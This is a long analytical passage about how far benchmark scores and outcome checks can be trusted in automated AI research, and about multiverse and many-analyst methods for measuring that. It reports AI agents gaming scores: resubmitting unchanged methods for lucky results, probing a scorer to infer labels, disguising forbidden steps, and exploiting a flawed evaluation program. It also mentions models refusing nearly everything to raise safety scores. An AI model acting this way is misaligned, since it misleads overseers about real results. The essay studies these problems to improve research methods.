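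The ten falls are also much stronger evidence together than separately. If training had no effect on IFEval scores and the runs were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The runs share five starting models, so they aren't fully independent, but even the chance of five falls out of five would be only 1 in 32. The methods almost certainly made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

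Chen and colleagues say in their appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Other descriptions are less careful. In the abstract, they say the methods work "while preserving general capability", and in the web version they say "largely preserving". Anthropic says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the IFEval results don't support that claim.

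### What 150 attempts do to a fixed check

Keeping the highest of many scores favours lucky ones here, as it did in private testing on Arena. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high on average. Real methods differ in quality, and luck couldn't make a useless one appear to close 82% of the gap. The bias matters more for the 26% result on sycophancy and for close comparisons between methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias. Their best protection against it is the hidden benchmark, because luck on the scored benchmarks doesn't make a method more likely to be lucky there.

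Some agents tried to exploit this luck. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed each case after reading the full record. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden step. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods as a winner.

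The 2.4% doesn't measure how much luck affected the results. Submitting the same method twice counts as cheating, but making a trivial change to a setting and resubmitting counts as ordinary research, even though random error gives the agent a second chance at a high score either way. The rule depends on the agent's intention, which the monitor has to infer largely from what the agent writes while it works.

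Scores can mislead for reasons other than luck. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. Among models that nobody has trained for a particular jailbreak benchmark, a higher score probably indicates better handling of harmful requests. But a model can also score high by refusing nearly everything. A search through hundreds of methods is likely to find such a model unless something rules it out, even though a person might never think of submitting one.

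In one of the larger experiments, on the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4-32B, the agents found a method with a safety score of 48. The researchers rejected it because the model had become too ready to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected in that experiment, 69 failed this check. The best method that passed had a safety score of 21.6. The lower end of its interval for excessive refusal was 1.024 on a scale from 1 to 10, exactly at the limit. The rejected method averaged 1.87. A company that could tolerate a little more refusal might reasonably have set the limit higher, and its headline result could then have been more than twice as large.

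Using several benchmarks is another defence, and Chen and colleagues tested it by having agents work on only one. For prompt injection, the resulting method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two others from the usual set, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. It still closed 69% on the hidden benchmark, so researchers relying on that test alone would have concluded that the method worked generally. Each of the main results has only one hidden benchmark, so this is a reason to give the Petri audits considerable weight.

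The study repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on three other benchmarks.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score may at some point stop meaning a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on two leaderboards. On prompt injection, the winner gained 6.6 points in Petri, and the method near the middle of the leaderboard gained 6.2. On deception, the winner did no better than the method near the middle. Goodhart's law would predict this pattern, but they note that the small models may have reached the limit of what they could learn, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect with eight audited methods.

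### Two earlier searches that found holes

Anthropic had seen agents exploit a score in its earlier project on weak teachers and strong students. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared the agents' score of 0.97 with the 0.23 that two of the researchers reached by tuning four known methods for seven days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Others changed a single answer and watched whether the score rose to work out the correct label. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which were right, so they no longer needed the weak teacher that the experiment was about.

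The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Wen and colleagues therefore recommended testing methods on entirely separate data. When they tested two of the agents' ideas this way, one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other only on mathematics.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the only meaningful human role in that project was proposing research directions. The agents did much better when each started from a different direction, but the researchers had also built the three datasets, removed patterns that the agents might exploit, and chosen the two models and the score. In the August study, starting the agents from human ideas made no detectable difference over 30 pairs of runs. Human ideas may have become unnecessary, at least for problems like these, but humans alone still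 chose what to measure.

The same thing can happen when the outcome is as simple as speed. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", which wrote low-level code for graphics processors, and claimed that it made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers ran the code and couldn't reproduce the gains. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation program that let it avoid the check for correct results, and withdrew the claims. People had written that program, and the search rewarded code that exploited their mistake, even though nobody disagreed about what "faster" meant.

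### Which choices the researchers varied

Chen and colleagues varied several choices besides the number of benchmarks, mostly in how the agents searched. When they restricted the agents working on sycophancy to training on example answers, the best result fell from 26% of the gap to about 5%. Allowing one further technique brought it back to 19%. They also removed the forum where agents shared results, the literature review and internet access. The results ranged from 17% to 29%, but each came from a single run, and the researchers say that repeated runs of one set-up differ by more than that. The 26% figure for sycophancy is therefore rather uncertain, even before allowing for the best-of-150 bias.

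In another variation, the researchers let the agents train with a method only if a judge model rated it surprising. On sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary search, but the ranking reversed in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the two searches tied at 41%, and the surprising method was far safer in the audit. Someone choosing between these methods would have to decide whether to trust the benchmarks or the audit.

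The researchers didn't report varying the list of failures, the procedure for admitting benchmarks, the limits on starting scores or the "same mechanism" rule. They also didn't report how the results would change with a different average, a different statistical test for lost capability, or an auditor from another company. These choices determine what counts as success, so the study gives much better evidence about what helps agents raise the scores than about how much the verdict depends on the scoring.

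Some of the missing tests would take little work. The evaluator returned a separate score for each benchmark, so anyone with the records could rank all the methods again by the arithmetic mean without training a model. This would show whether the winners change, but not what the agents would have found if they had aimed for the arithmetic mean from the start. A second judge model could also regrade the existing audit conversations. Testing the "same mechanism" rule would take more work, because someone would have to find and validate new benchmarks.

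### The same model without a score to raise

The agents in the August study always had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions with no such number. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

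They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

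This check relies on judgment and has obvious weaknesses. It covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this and have released the reviews so that other experts can disagree. Ordinary peer review isn't a reliable alternative. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Still, both agents' papers broke the conference's page limit, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the humans.

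The contrast with the August study comes partly from feedback. An agent that has closed 10% of a gap can measure how much remains and whether its next attempt is better. In the open-ended study, the agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment had settled anything. When reviews were unfavourable, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

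Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. With so few runs, this may not be typical, but it fits the idea that a fixed score itself tempts agents to cheat, since an agent that isn't scored can't resubmit a method hoping for a lucky score.

A reliable AI reviewer could in principle supply the missing score. The agent's AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, which agrees with the human verdict. But since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the humans just as often. To check whether the AI reviewer can recognize good papers, someone would have to decide which papers are good and test it on those too.

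## Measuring how much the choices change the result

Chen and colleagues didn't vary some choices, such as the type of average or the auditor. To measure how much a verdict depends on these choices, someone has to hold the claim fixed, change whatever a competent person might have done differently, and record how much the result changes. Researchers in other fields have done this in two ways.

In a many-analyst study, organisers give the same data and hypothesis to many research teams. Each team analyses the data separately, as it thinks best, and reports an estimate and a conclusion. Since the data are identical, any differences in the results come from what the teams did. The organisers usually promise every team authorship of the final paper whatever the team finds, so nobody gains from a striking result.

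In a multiverse analysis, one team does the varying itself, in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that each result either agrees with it or doesn't.
2. List the decisions in the analysis and the reasonable options for each.
3. Remove options that are mistaken or that answer a different question, ideally before seeing any results.
4. Run every combination that remains.
5. Report the full spread of results, how many agree with the claim, and which decision moves them most.

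A many-analyst study captures choices that people actually make, including some that nobody would think to list. A multiverse analysis covers combinations that no team picked, and lets researchers change one decision while keeping the rest fixed.

### Three studies with human analysts

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each team chose which other facts to adjust for, such as a player's position or league, and the 29 analyses used 21 different combinations. The teams' estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players.

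Someone who read only one of these reports might have learned that dark-skinned players had nearly three times the odds of a red card that light-skinned players had, or that their odds were slightly lower. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not account for the spread, so it doesn't seem to be the result of bad analysts.

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes a similar exercise with brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Seventy teams tested nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular brain region, and answered yes or no to each. They largely agreed on four, with 84.3% saying yes to one and 5.7% saying yes to each of the other three. Between 21.4% and 37.1% said yes to each of the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a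 possible maximum of 50%.

The teams' results were more alike than their answers. Each team first mapped how strongly every part of the brain had responded, and teams with very similar maps still gave different answers. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found support for four of the hypotheses, including three to which most teams had said no. A majority vote among analysts can therefore differ from what their combined results support. The organisers also looked for choices that predicted a team's answers. The strongest predictor, the smoothness of the team's map, explained only about 4% of the variation in answers, by a rough statistical measure.

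Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough attempt to explain such a spread in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data from 31 countries. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. Slightly more than half showed no significant effect, a quarter a negative one, and 16.9% a positive one. Some teams drew two conclusions, making 89 in total. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

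Breznau and colleagues catalogued 166 decisions and team characteristics, then tried to predict the results from the 107 that at least three teams shared. Research design accounted for 2.6% of the total variance and the researchers' own characteristics for at most 1.2%. Breznau and colleagues could not explain 95.2% of the variance.

The 95.2% is the share of the variation that a statistical summary of the listed decisions couldn't predict. It isn't random, since each model would give the same number if someone ran it again. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models, and there 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. The simulated models differ only in their specifications, so much of the remaining variance presumably comes from decisions that matter only in combination.

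Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses. Teams could choose between measures of immigration and between six kinds of social policy, from pensions to housing. Immigration might well reduce support for one policy and not another, so two teams with opposite results could both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that the study reproduced a common situation, in which researchers start with a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both seem right, in that the spread can reflect differences between the hypotheses tested and researchers often face this situation. The claim "Method A makes the model better at programming" is at least as vague as the immigration hypothesis.

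The teams also interpreted their results differently. The share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

### Twelve analyses of one claim

Suppose the hypothetical team from the SWE-bench example has two training methods, A and B, and claims that each makes a model better at fixing bugs. Each model attempted each bug five times. The team could reasonably report the average success rate, the share of bugs fixed at least once, or the share fixed every time. It could use a basic harness or one that drafts several patches and submits the most promising one. Some runs crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, and the team could count those as failures or drop them. Three metrics, two harnesses and two rules for crashed runs give 12 analyses of each claim. The table shows the gain over the old model in percentage points.

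| Method and metric | Basic harness, crashes fail | Basic harness, crashes dropped | Drafting harness, crashes fail | Drafting harness, crashes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, average success | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| A, fixed at least once | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A, fixed every time | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B, average success | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| B, fixed at least once | −1 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| B, fixed every time | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

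Method A helps in all 12 analyses, by 5 points on average, so the claim that it helps doesn't depend on any of these choices. The claim that it helps by at least 6 points holds in only 5 of the 12.

Method B helps in seven of the 12 analyses. The team could publish the 5 and a rival could publish the −3 without either making a technical error. But B always raises the share of bugs that the model fixes on every attempt, and it does worse with the drafting harness. Perhaps it makes the model more consistent and less varied, so that extra drafts help less. The team should then give up the general claim, but could keep the narrower claim that B makes the model more reliable on bugs it can fix, which holds in all four relevant analyses.

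Seven out of 12 doesn't mean that B has a 58% chance of working, because the 12 analyses use the same bugs and their number depends on what the team chose to list. If the team added a fourth metric, the share of bugs fixed at least four times out of five, the signs would probably match those for bugs fixed every time. B would then help in 11 of 16 analyses, or 69%, even though the team would have learned very little more about B.

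A choice explains variation to the extent that the average result differs between its options. In the table, Method A's average gain is 5.5, 2.25 and 7.25 points under the three metrics, and the differences between those averages account for 76% of the variance among its 12 results. The harness accounts for 18%, the crash rule for 4%, and particular combinations of choices for the other 2%. These shares add up to 100% only because the team varied nothing else.

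### What a confidence interval leaves out

Suppose the team publishes only the first result for method A, a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 1.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 9.3. The interval describes the uncertainty from testing these 500 bugs instead of another 500 of the same kind. It doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of metric, harness or crash rule, because the results of one analysis don't show what a different analysis would have found.

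Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) named the missing part in *Nonstandard Errors*. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples, and a nonstandard error measures how much it varies between researchers with the same sample. They write the estimate of team j as

X_j = e_j + ε_j

where e_j is what the team's method would give with unlimited data and ε_j is the sampling error. If the two parts are independent, their variances add up.

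For method A, the variance of the 12 gains is about 5.7, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The sampling variance is 1.7², or about 2.9. If the 5.7 is entirely due to choices, the total variance is 8.6, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Using four times as many bugs would halve the standard error, and with it the width of the published interval, but would reduce the total standard deviation only to about 2.5 points.

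This sum treats the metric as if the team had picked it at random, which is questionable. A customer who cares only about bugs fixed every time has no use for the other two metrics, so for that customer the variation between metrics isn't uncertainty. Engzell's objection rests on the same point.

To measure nonstandard errors, Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 teams 720 million trading records from a European futures market and asked them to test six hypotheses. One was that market efficiency hadn't changed over time, for which the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year. The researchers measured the spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because one team's estimate, an increase of 74,491% a year, would have dominated a standard deviation.

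The spread for market efficiency was 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, which corresponds to a spread of 3.4 on a bell curve, so the teams' estimates were about twice as spread out as sampling error alone would make them. One reason was that some teams compared price movements over seconds with those over minutes, while others compared days with months. The shorter comparisons tended to show efficiency falling, and some of the longer ones showed it rising. The spread was smaller for more concrete questions, such as the trend in clients' share of trading.

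Most teams underestimated how much their results would differ. Outside researchers then reviewed the teams' papers, and the teams also saw the five highest-rated papers. By the end, the spread of results had fallen by 47.2%.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show the same gap in AI evaluation, since the estimates under its two other rules for handling cheating fell outside the confidence interval under its standard rule.

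### AI agents as the analysts

The futures-market study took about 27 years of researchers' time. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes a smaller version, in which 150 Claude agents tested six similar hypotheses on ten years of trading in a US stock fund. This version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

The agents disagreed too, but a single choice sometimes explained almost all of the disagreement. Their estimates of the trend in trading volume had a spread of 10.69 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance came from whether an agent counted dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. The dollar figure rises with the fund's price even if the same number of shares changes hands, so this is hardly a disagreement about evidence. Specifying dollars or shares in the claim would have settled it. The disagreement about market efficiency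 was harder to settle, since no single choice explained more than 17% of the variance.

The agents considered fewer methods than the human teams had. Written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread of their results. The spread collapsed once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. The researchers had to isolate the agents from one another because some had found and copied other agents' work in trial runs. Agreement among AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right. Some of the human teams may also have converged by imitation.

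*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* tested whether a person can steer such agents towards a preferred answer, using 4,946 runs with four language models on three datasets, including the football data. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and others were told to look hard for analyses that supported it. Between these extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, and it rejected runs far more often when the agent had been told to look hard for support than when it had been told the hypothesis was implausible, but the difference persisted among the runs it approved. The largest gap was on data from a randomised trial of AI coding tools, so a sound experiment doesn't prevent this kind of steering. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible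 made much less difference than asking for support.

Some choices are too small for anyone to report, and few readers would think to ask about them. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), programs for the same task broke ties differently when sorting records, and this changed which record counted as a person's or item's first.

### Varying the choices in AI benchmarks

Evaluators can apply the same method to benchmark scores, and for some choices it takes little work. In the invented example, only the second harness requires new runs. The team can test the other metrics and the other rule for crashes by rescoring its records.

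In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) varied the choice of tasks by using many versions of a procedure for removing near-duplicate questions from four benchmarks, including GPQA and IFEval. They compared the resulting rankings of 66 models with those from the full benchmarks. The rank correlation fell below 0.95 in about 16% of the versions.

That is fairly reassuring for broad comparisons, but with 66 models, 0.95 still allows a typical model to move about six places. A claim that a new model has overtaken its nearest rival could therefore easily fail in a version that counts as agreeing with the full benchmark.

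The mix of questions also matters. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) combines 54 benchmarks and finds that rankings can shift when an evaluator weights their contents differently or draws a new sample from them. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, tries several prompts for each task and treats a model's best and average scores as separate metrics. If a model averages 60 and reaches 68 with its best prompt, it is unfair to compare the 68 with the score of a rival that was tested with only one prompt.

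These studies mostly vary one kind of choice at a time. They don't show how often a claim about a training method would still hold if the prompts, metric, harness and tasks all changed at once.

### Who decides which choices are defensible

The third step of a multiverse analysis, removing unreasonable options, requires the same kind of judgment that the method is supposed to measure. *When AI Analysts Disagree* divides the work among four agents. One lists the possible choices in a published paper, and a second rates each of them against a written standard before anyone has an estimate. A third runs the approved combinations, and a fourth checks the work. This stops anyone from rejecting an option because they dislike its result, but it doesn't make the ratings correct. In three of the ten papers examined, the second agent rejected the main choice in the published analysis, which the paper's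 authors and the journal had presumably thought defensible.

If the standard for including an analysis is too loose, mistakes count as differences of judgment. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse analysis assumes that every included method is correct. But four of the 70 brain-imaging teams used models that did not separate the response to possible gains from general activity in the task. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that avoidable pitfalls contributed to the disagreement in many-analyst studies. To that extent, the published spreads of results overstate how much competent analysts must disagree.

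If the list of options is too short, the spread will be too small. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from one large set of AI analyses fell outside the list of choices the researchers had prepared. A team that tested only the listed options would have missed those items.

An assumption that all the analysts share is harder to notice because it makes their results agree. All 12 analyses of method A use the same 500 bugs and the same test suites. If the training data for method A included the published fixes, every analysis could show a gain even though the claim was false. Similarly, many metrics calculated from the output of Sakana's flawed evaluation program could all have indicated that Sakana's code was faster.

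A multiverse analysis is most convincing when critics of the claim help list the options, because they are more likely to question assumptions that the team never thought of as choices. Critics should propose their options before seeing the results, since a determined critic could otherwise keep adding options until one reverses the sign of the effect.

### Effects large enough to survive

People who trust outcome checks can reasonably reply that many effects are larger than any difference these choices make. One jailbreak method stayed well ahead of another under all eight of Wan and colleagues' graders, and GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 whether or not it uses OpenAI's preferred harness.

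Methods A and B show why the size of the average gain matters so much. The choices change the results of both methods by about the same amount, with a standard deviation across the 12 results of 2.4 points for A and 2.5 for B. The claim for A still holds because its average gain is 5 points, while B's is only 0.75.

The direction of a result also tends to hold up better than its statistical significance. In six of the ten papers that *When AI Analysts Disagree* examined, at least one main conclusion kept its direction in 93% or more of the valid analyses. Only two papers had a main conclusion that kept both its direction and its significance in more than half. The papers were in management and economics, where effects are often small, and the AI agent's choice of a strict significance test caused some of the failures. Gains from a new training method are often small too, and the choices in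 the invented example could easily reverse a gain of two or three points on a benchmark.

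## Whether capabilities research is still easier to check than alignment research

The choice of metric can reverse a two-point gain on an honesty benchmark, just as it can on a coding benchmark. Many researchers still think capabilities research is much easier to check than alignment research, for reasons that don't depend on benchmarks being perfect.

### Where the claimed difference comes from

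The terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" come from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Bowkis and colleagues, who adopted them, argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research because the two fields try to change different properties of models. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats, and the properties it targets are "generally easy to measure". An alignment team wants to know whether a model will do serious unintended harm once deployed, and it can't safely find out by deploying the model. It has to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model to be deployed.

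Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks only where human judgment is systematically wrong and nobody notices. People would struggle to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one reliably, so they can supervise an AI system that labels pictures. By contrast, most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

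In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, evaluators look at a precise score, such as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they can run further experiments to find out. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, they can only think and argue. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because experiments and mathematics could test it.

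Capabilities research also requires judgment, such as interpreting experiments and choosing promising ideas, and some alignment research has a measurable goal, such as lowering a model's rate of sycophancy. Carlsmith thinks much empirical alignment research is about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, and perhaps as hard as some capabilities research. He worries more about conceptual alignment work, such as describing how an AI system might become dangerous or arguing that one is safe enough to use, because people have a poor record of settling such questions by argument.

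Even a scale from easy to hard may be too simple, because tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy-to-verify" and "hard-to-verify" to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Checking a proof can take a referee six months, but nobody knows what would settle a dispute about whether an AI system could have interests of its own, and a larger budget might not help.

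### The case for a difference in degree

The objection to the claimed difference can be put as a short argument:

1. A team that reports a capabilities gain usually wants people to believe something broader than the score, such as that its model is better at programming.
2. Nobody measures that broader property directly. The team uses a proxy, such as the share of bugs for which the model's patch passes the tests.
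3. Choosing the proxy and deciding what the result shows take the same kind of judgment that alignment researchers use.
4. Both fields therefore rely on judgment, and they differ only in how much.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that alignment research tasks that seem crisp contain "many judgement calls about details", and the audits of coding benchmarks found many such calls in capabilities research too. Alex Tamkin observed in a 2023 conference talk that machine-learning researchers had largely left it to benchmark creators to turn an abstract task into something measurable. A capabilities team that uses an existing benchmark therefore accepts someone else's answer to the fuzzy question of how to measure the task, and may never think about it.

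Capabilities research may also look easier to check than it is because of the tasks people choose to measure. *Benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks contain too many tasks on which a model can improve its score step by step. Such tasks are also good for training, so benchmark results overestimate what models can do elsewhere. Its evidence that models do worse on manually graded tasks is anecdotal. But if a programmer's most valuable work is deciding what to build, then capabilities research also has a large part that is hard to check and that the usual scores leave out.

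The first two steps of the argument hold for most claims that people care about, but not all. If a team claims only that a new design reaches a lower loss on a certain body of text with the same computing power, measuring the loss tests the claim directly. Alignment researchers can make equally narrow claims, for example that a training method makes a model contradict itself less often on a particular test. Some of the apparent difference between the fields comes from comparing a narrow capability claim with a broad alignment claim, such as "this model is honest".

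The last step is true, but a difference in degree can still be large enough for a method to work in one case and fail in the other. The number of judgment calls doesn't settle much either, because many of them don't affect the verdict. In the comments on Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued that fuzzy judgment runs through all automated research, from how an agent structures its code to which patterns it flags as interesting, so reviewers can't isolate it and check it separately. Leike replied that most of these calls arguably don't matter much. A multiverse analysis could show who is right about a given experiment, if someone can list the calls and rerun the experiment with different ones.

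### Rules that people fix in advance

Someone who accepts that every check involves judgment may still prefer judgment that people exercise once, in public, before they know the results, and then apply to everyone. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but good tests let anyone check a proposed solution quickly. Suppose writing and auditing a benchmark's tests takes 2,000 hours, and a panel of experts needs ten hours to assess one claim. The benchmark saves time once it has been used to check more than 200 claims. Critics can also search public tests for mistakes, as they did with SWE-bench, and one repair then corrects every score that depended on the faulty test, whereas finding out that a referee misjudged one paper does much less to improve the assessment of the next.

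The historian Theodore Porter studied why people came to trust rules of this sort. In *Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argued that private, unwritten knowledge works best within close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal methods suit large audiences. His university page, *Theodore Porter*, describes quantitative objectivity as a form of standardization that uses rules to restrain the personal and subjective. A benchmark score fits this description well. A customer with no reason to trust a model's developers can still compare the model's score with a rival's.

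Porter's history also suggests that people sometimes adopt rules for reasons other than accuracy. Rounded Globe's *Ted's Numbers* summarises his best-known thesis, that modern democracies rely on numbers because their bureaucracies are weak. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's work in Issues in Science and Technology, high-energy physicists depend mainly on knowing which colleagues they can trust, and less on formal refereeing. AI companies can't rely on that kind of trust when they address the public, so they would have reason to publish scores even if expert opinion were the better guide.

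Fixed rules can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes Porter's account of actuaries who resisted standard methods of calculation because they thought a sound insurance company depended on judgment and discretion. They feared that uniform rules would produce "uniform errors". A hundred insurers that use the same faulty table may all fail together, whereas if each misjudged its premiums in a different way, some would charge too little and others too much. Similarly, a coding benchmark that rewards a bad habit will reward it in every model that developers tune to that benchmark.

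The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison found a related problem in scientific atlases. Many nineteenth-century atlas makers preferred photographs and other mechanical images because these kept out the artist's interpretation. But the images also reproduced the quirks of individual specimens, and twentieth-century scientists increasingly relied on trained judgment to pick out what mattered. Porter made a similar point in an interview for Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, saying that professional discretion can temper rules. METR exercised such discretion when it declined to rely on its own standard time-horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

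Fixing a rule in advance has advantages for outcome checks in both fields. An honesty benchmark can be as public, reusable and open to audit as a coding benchmark, and the August 2026 study of automated alignment research used fixed benchmarks for all ten of its failures. Capabilities research benefits more only if more of its important questions can be checked by such a rule. This is probably true, but developers tend to study what they can score, which makes it hard to know how large the difference is.

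### Correction by later outcomes

A bad capabilities benchmark can mislead people for a while, but eventually somebody uses the model. If coding scores rise for years and programmers get no more done, the programmers will notice. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin argues that this feedback is usually safe enough to learn from. A developer who wants an AI system to make money could score it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and finally on the value of a company. Each step measures the goal more directly and risks more money, but even a reckless company could try the final step a few times and learn something.

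Revenue says little about any particular benchmark, however, because it also depends on prices, advertising, competitors and the growth of the market. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a new benchmark tracks usefulness. If it does, a model chosen with it has an 80% chance of raising revenue. If it doesn't, the chance is still 60%, because the market is growing. When revenue rises, the company should become only slightly more confident in the benchmark:

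0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%.

A fall in revenue would lower its confidence to 33%, which is more informative but still not decisive.

A randomised trial, in which some customers get the new model and others keep the old one, would do better. If a useful benchmark would lead to a successful trial 90% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time, a success would raise the company's confidence that the benchmark is useful from 50% to 82%. But the company would still have to decide what counts as success. Customers might stay longer with a model that flatters them, and if the company counted that as success, the trial would support a bad benchmark.

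Correction by later outcomes is slow and noisy, but a company can be wrong about a benchmark for two years and still replace it. Alignment researchers get the same kind of correction for everyday failures. When a commenter suggested to Leike that models might be hiding their misalignment from audits, he cited several other sources of evidence, including the millions of people who use the models daily. Users can complain about a model that flatters them or deletes their files, and the developer can retrain it.

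Ordinary use reveals much less about failures that are rare or need unusual circumstances. If n independent trials produce no failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. After ten million customer-service conversations without a serious failure, the rate in such conversations is probably below three in ten million. But those conversations include no relevant trials if the worry is that a model would behave differently when it had a real chance to take control of a company's computers. A direct trial might do irreversible damage, which is why Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks the safe feedback that eventually corrected physicists' belief in the aether.

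Even if the two fields used equally good benchmarks, they would still differ in what happens after a check gives the wrong answer. Safe and fairly direct feedback exists for most of what capabilities researchers try to improve, but it is missing for the alignment failures that people fear most. Both fields have exceptions. Nobody can safely find out by direct trial whether a model could help somebody cause mass casualties, which is a capability question, and ordinary use provides plenty of evidence about whether a model is sycophantic, which is an alignment question.

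### Whether experts agree more about bugs than about honesty

There is little evidence on whether programmers agree more about when a bug is fixed than researchers do about what honesty requires, though it seems natural to think so.

People in AI safety can disagree about strategy, or about benchmarks in general, and still agree on whether a particular answer was a lie. There are signs of that broader disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts and found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might expect. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* asked people in the field about the value of safety and alignment benchmarks, rather than mainly about capability benchmarks such as coding. One of its notes defines a "useless" benchmark as one whose results people should no longer treat as evidence about behaviour outside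 the test.

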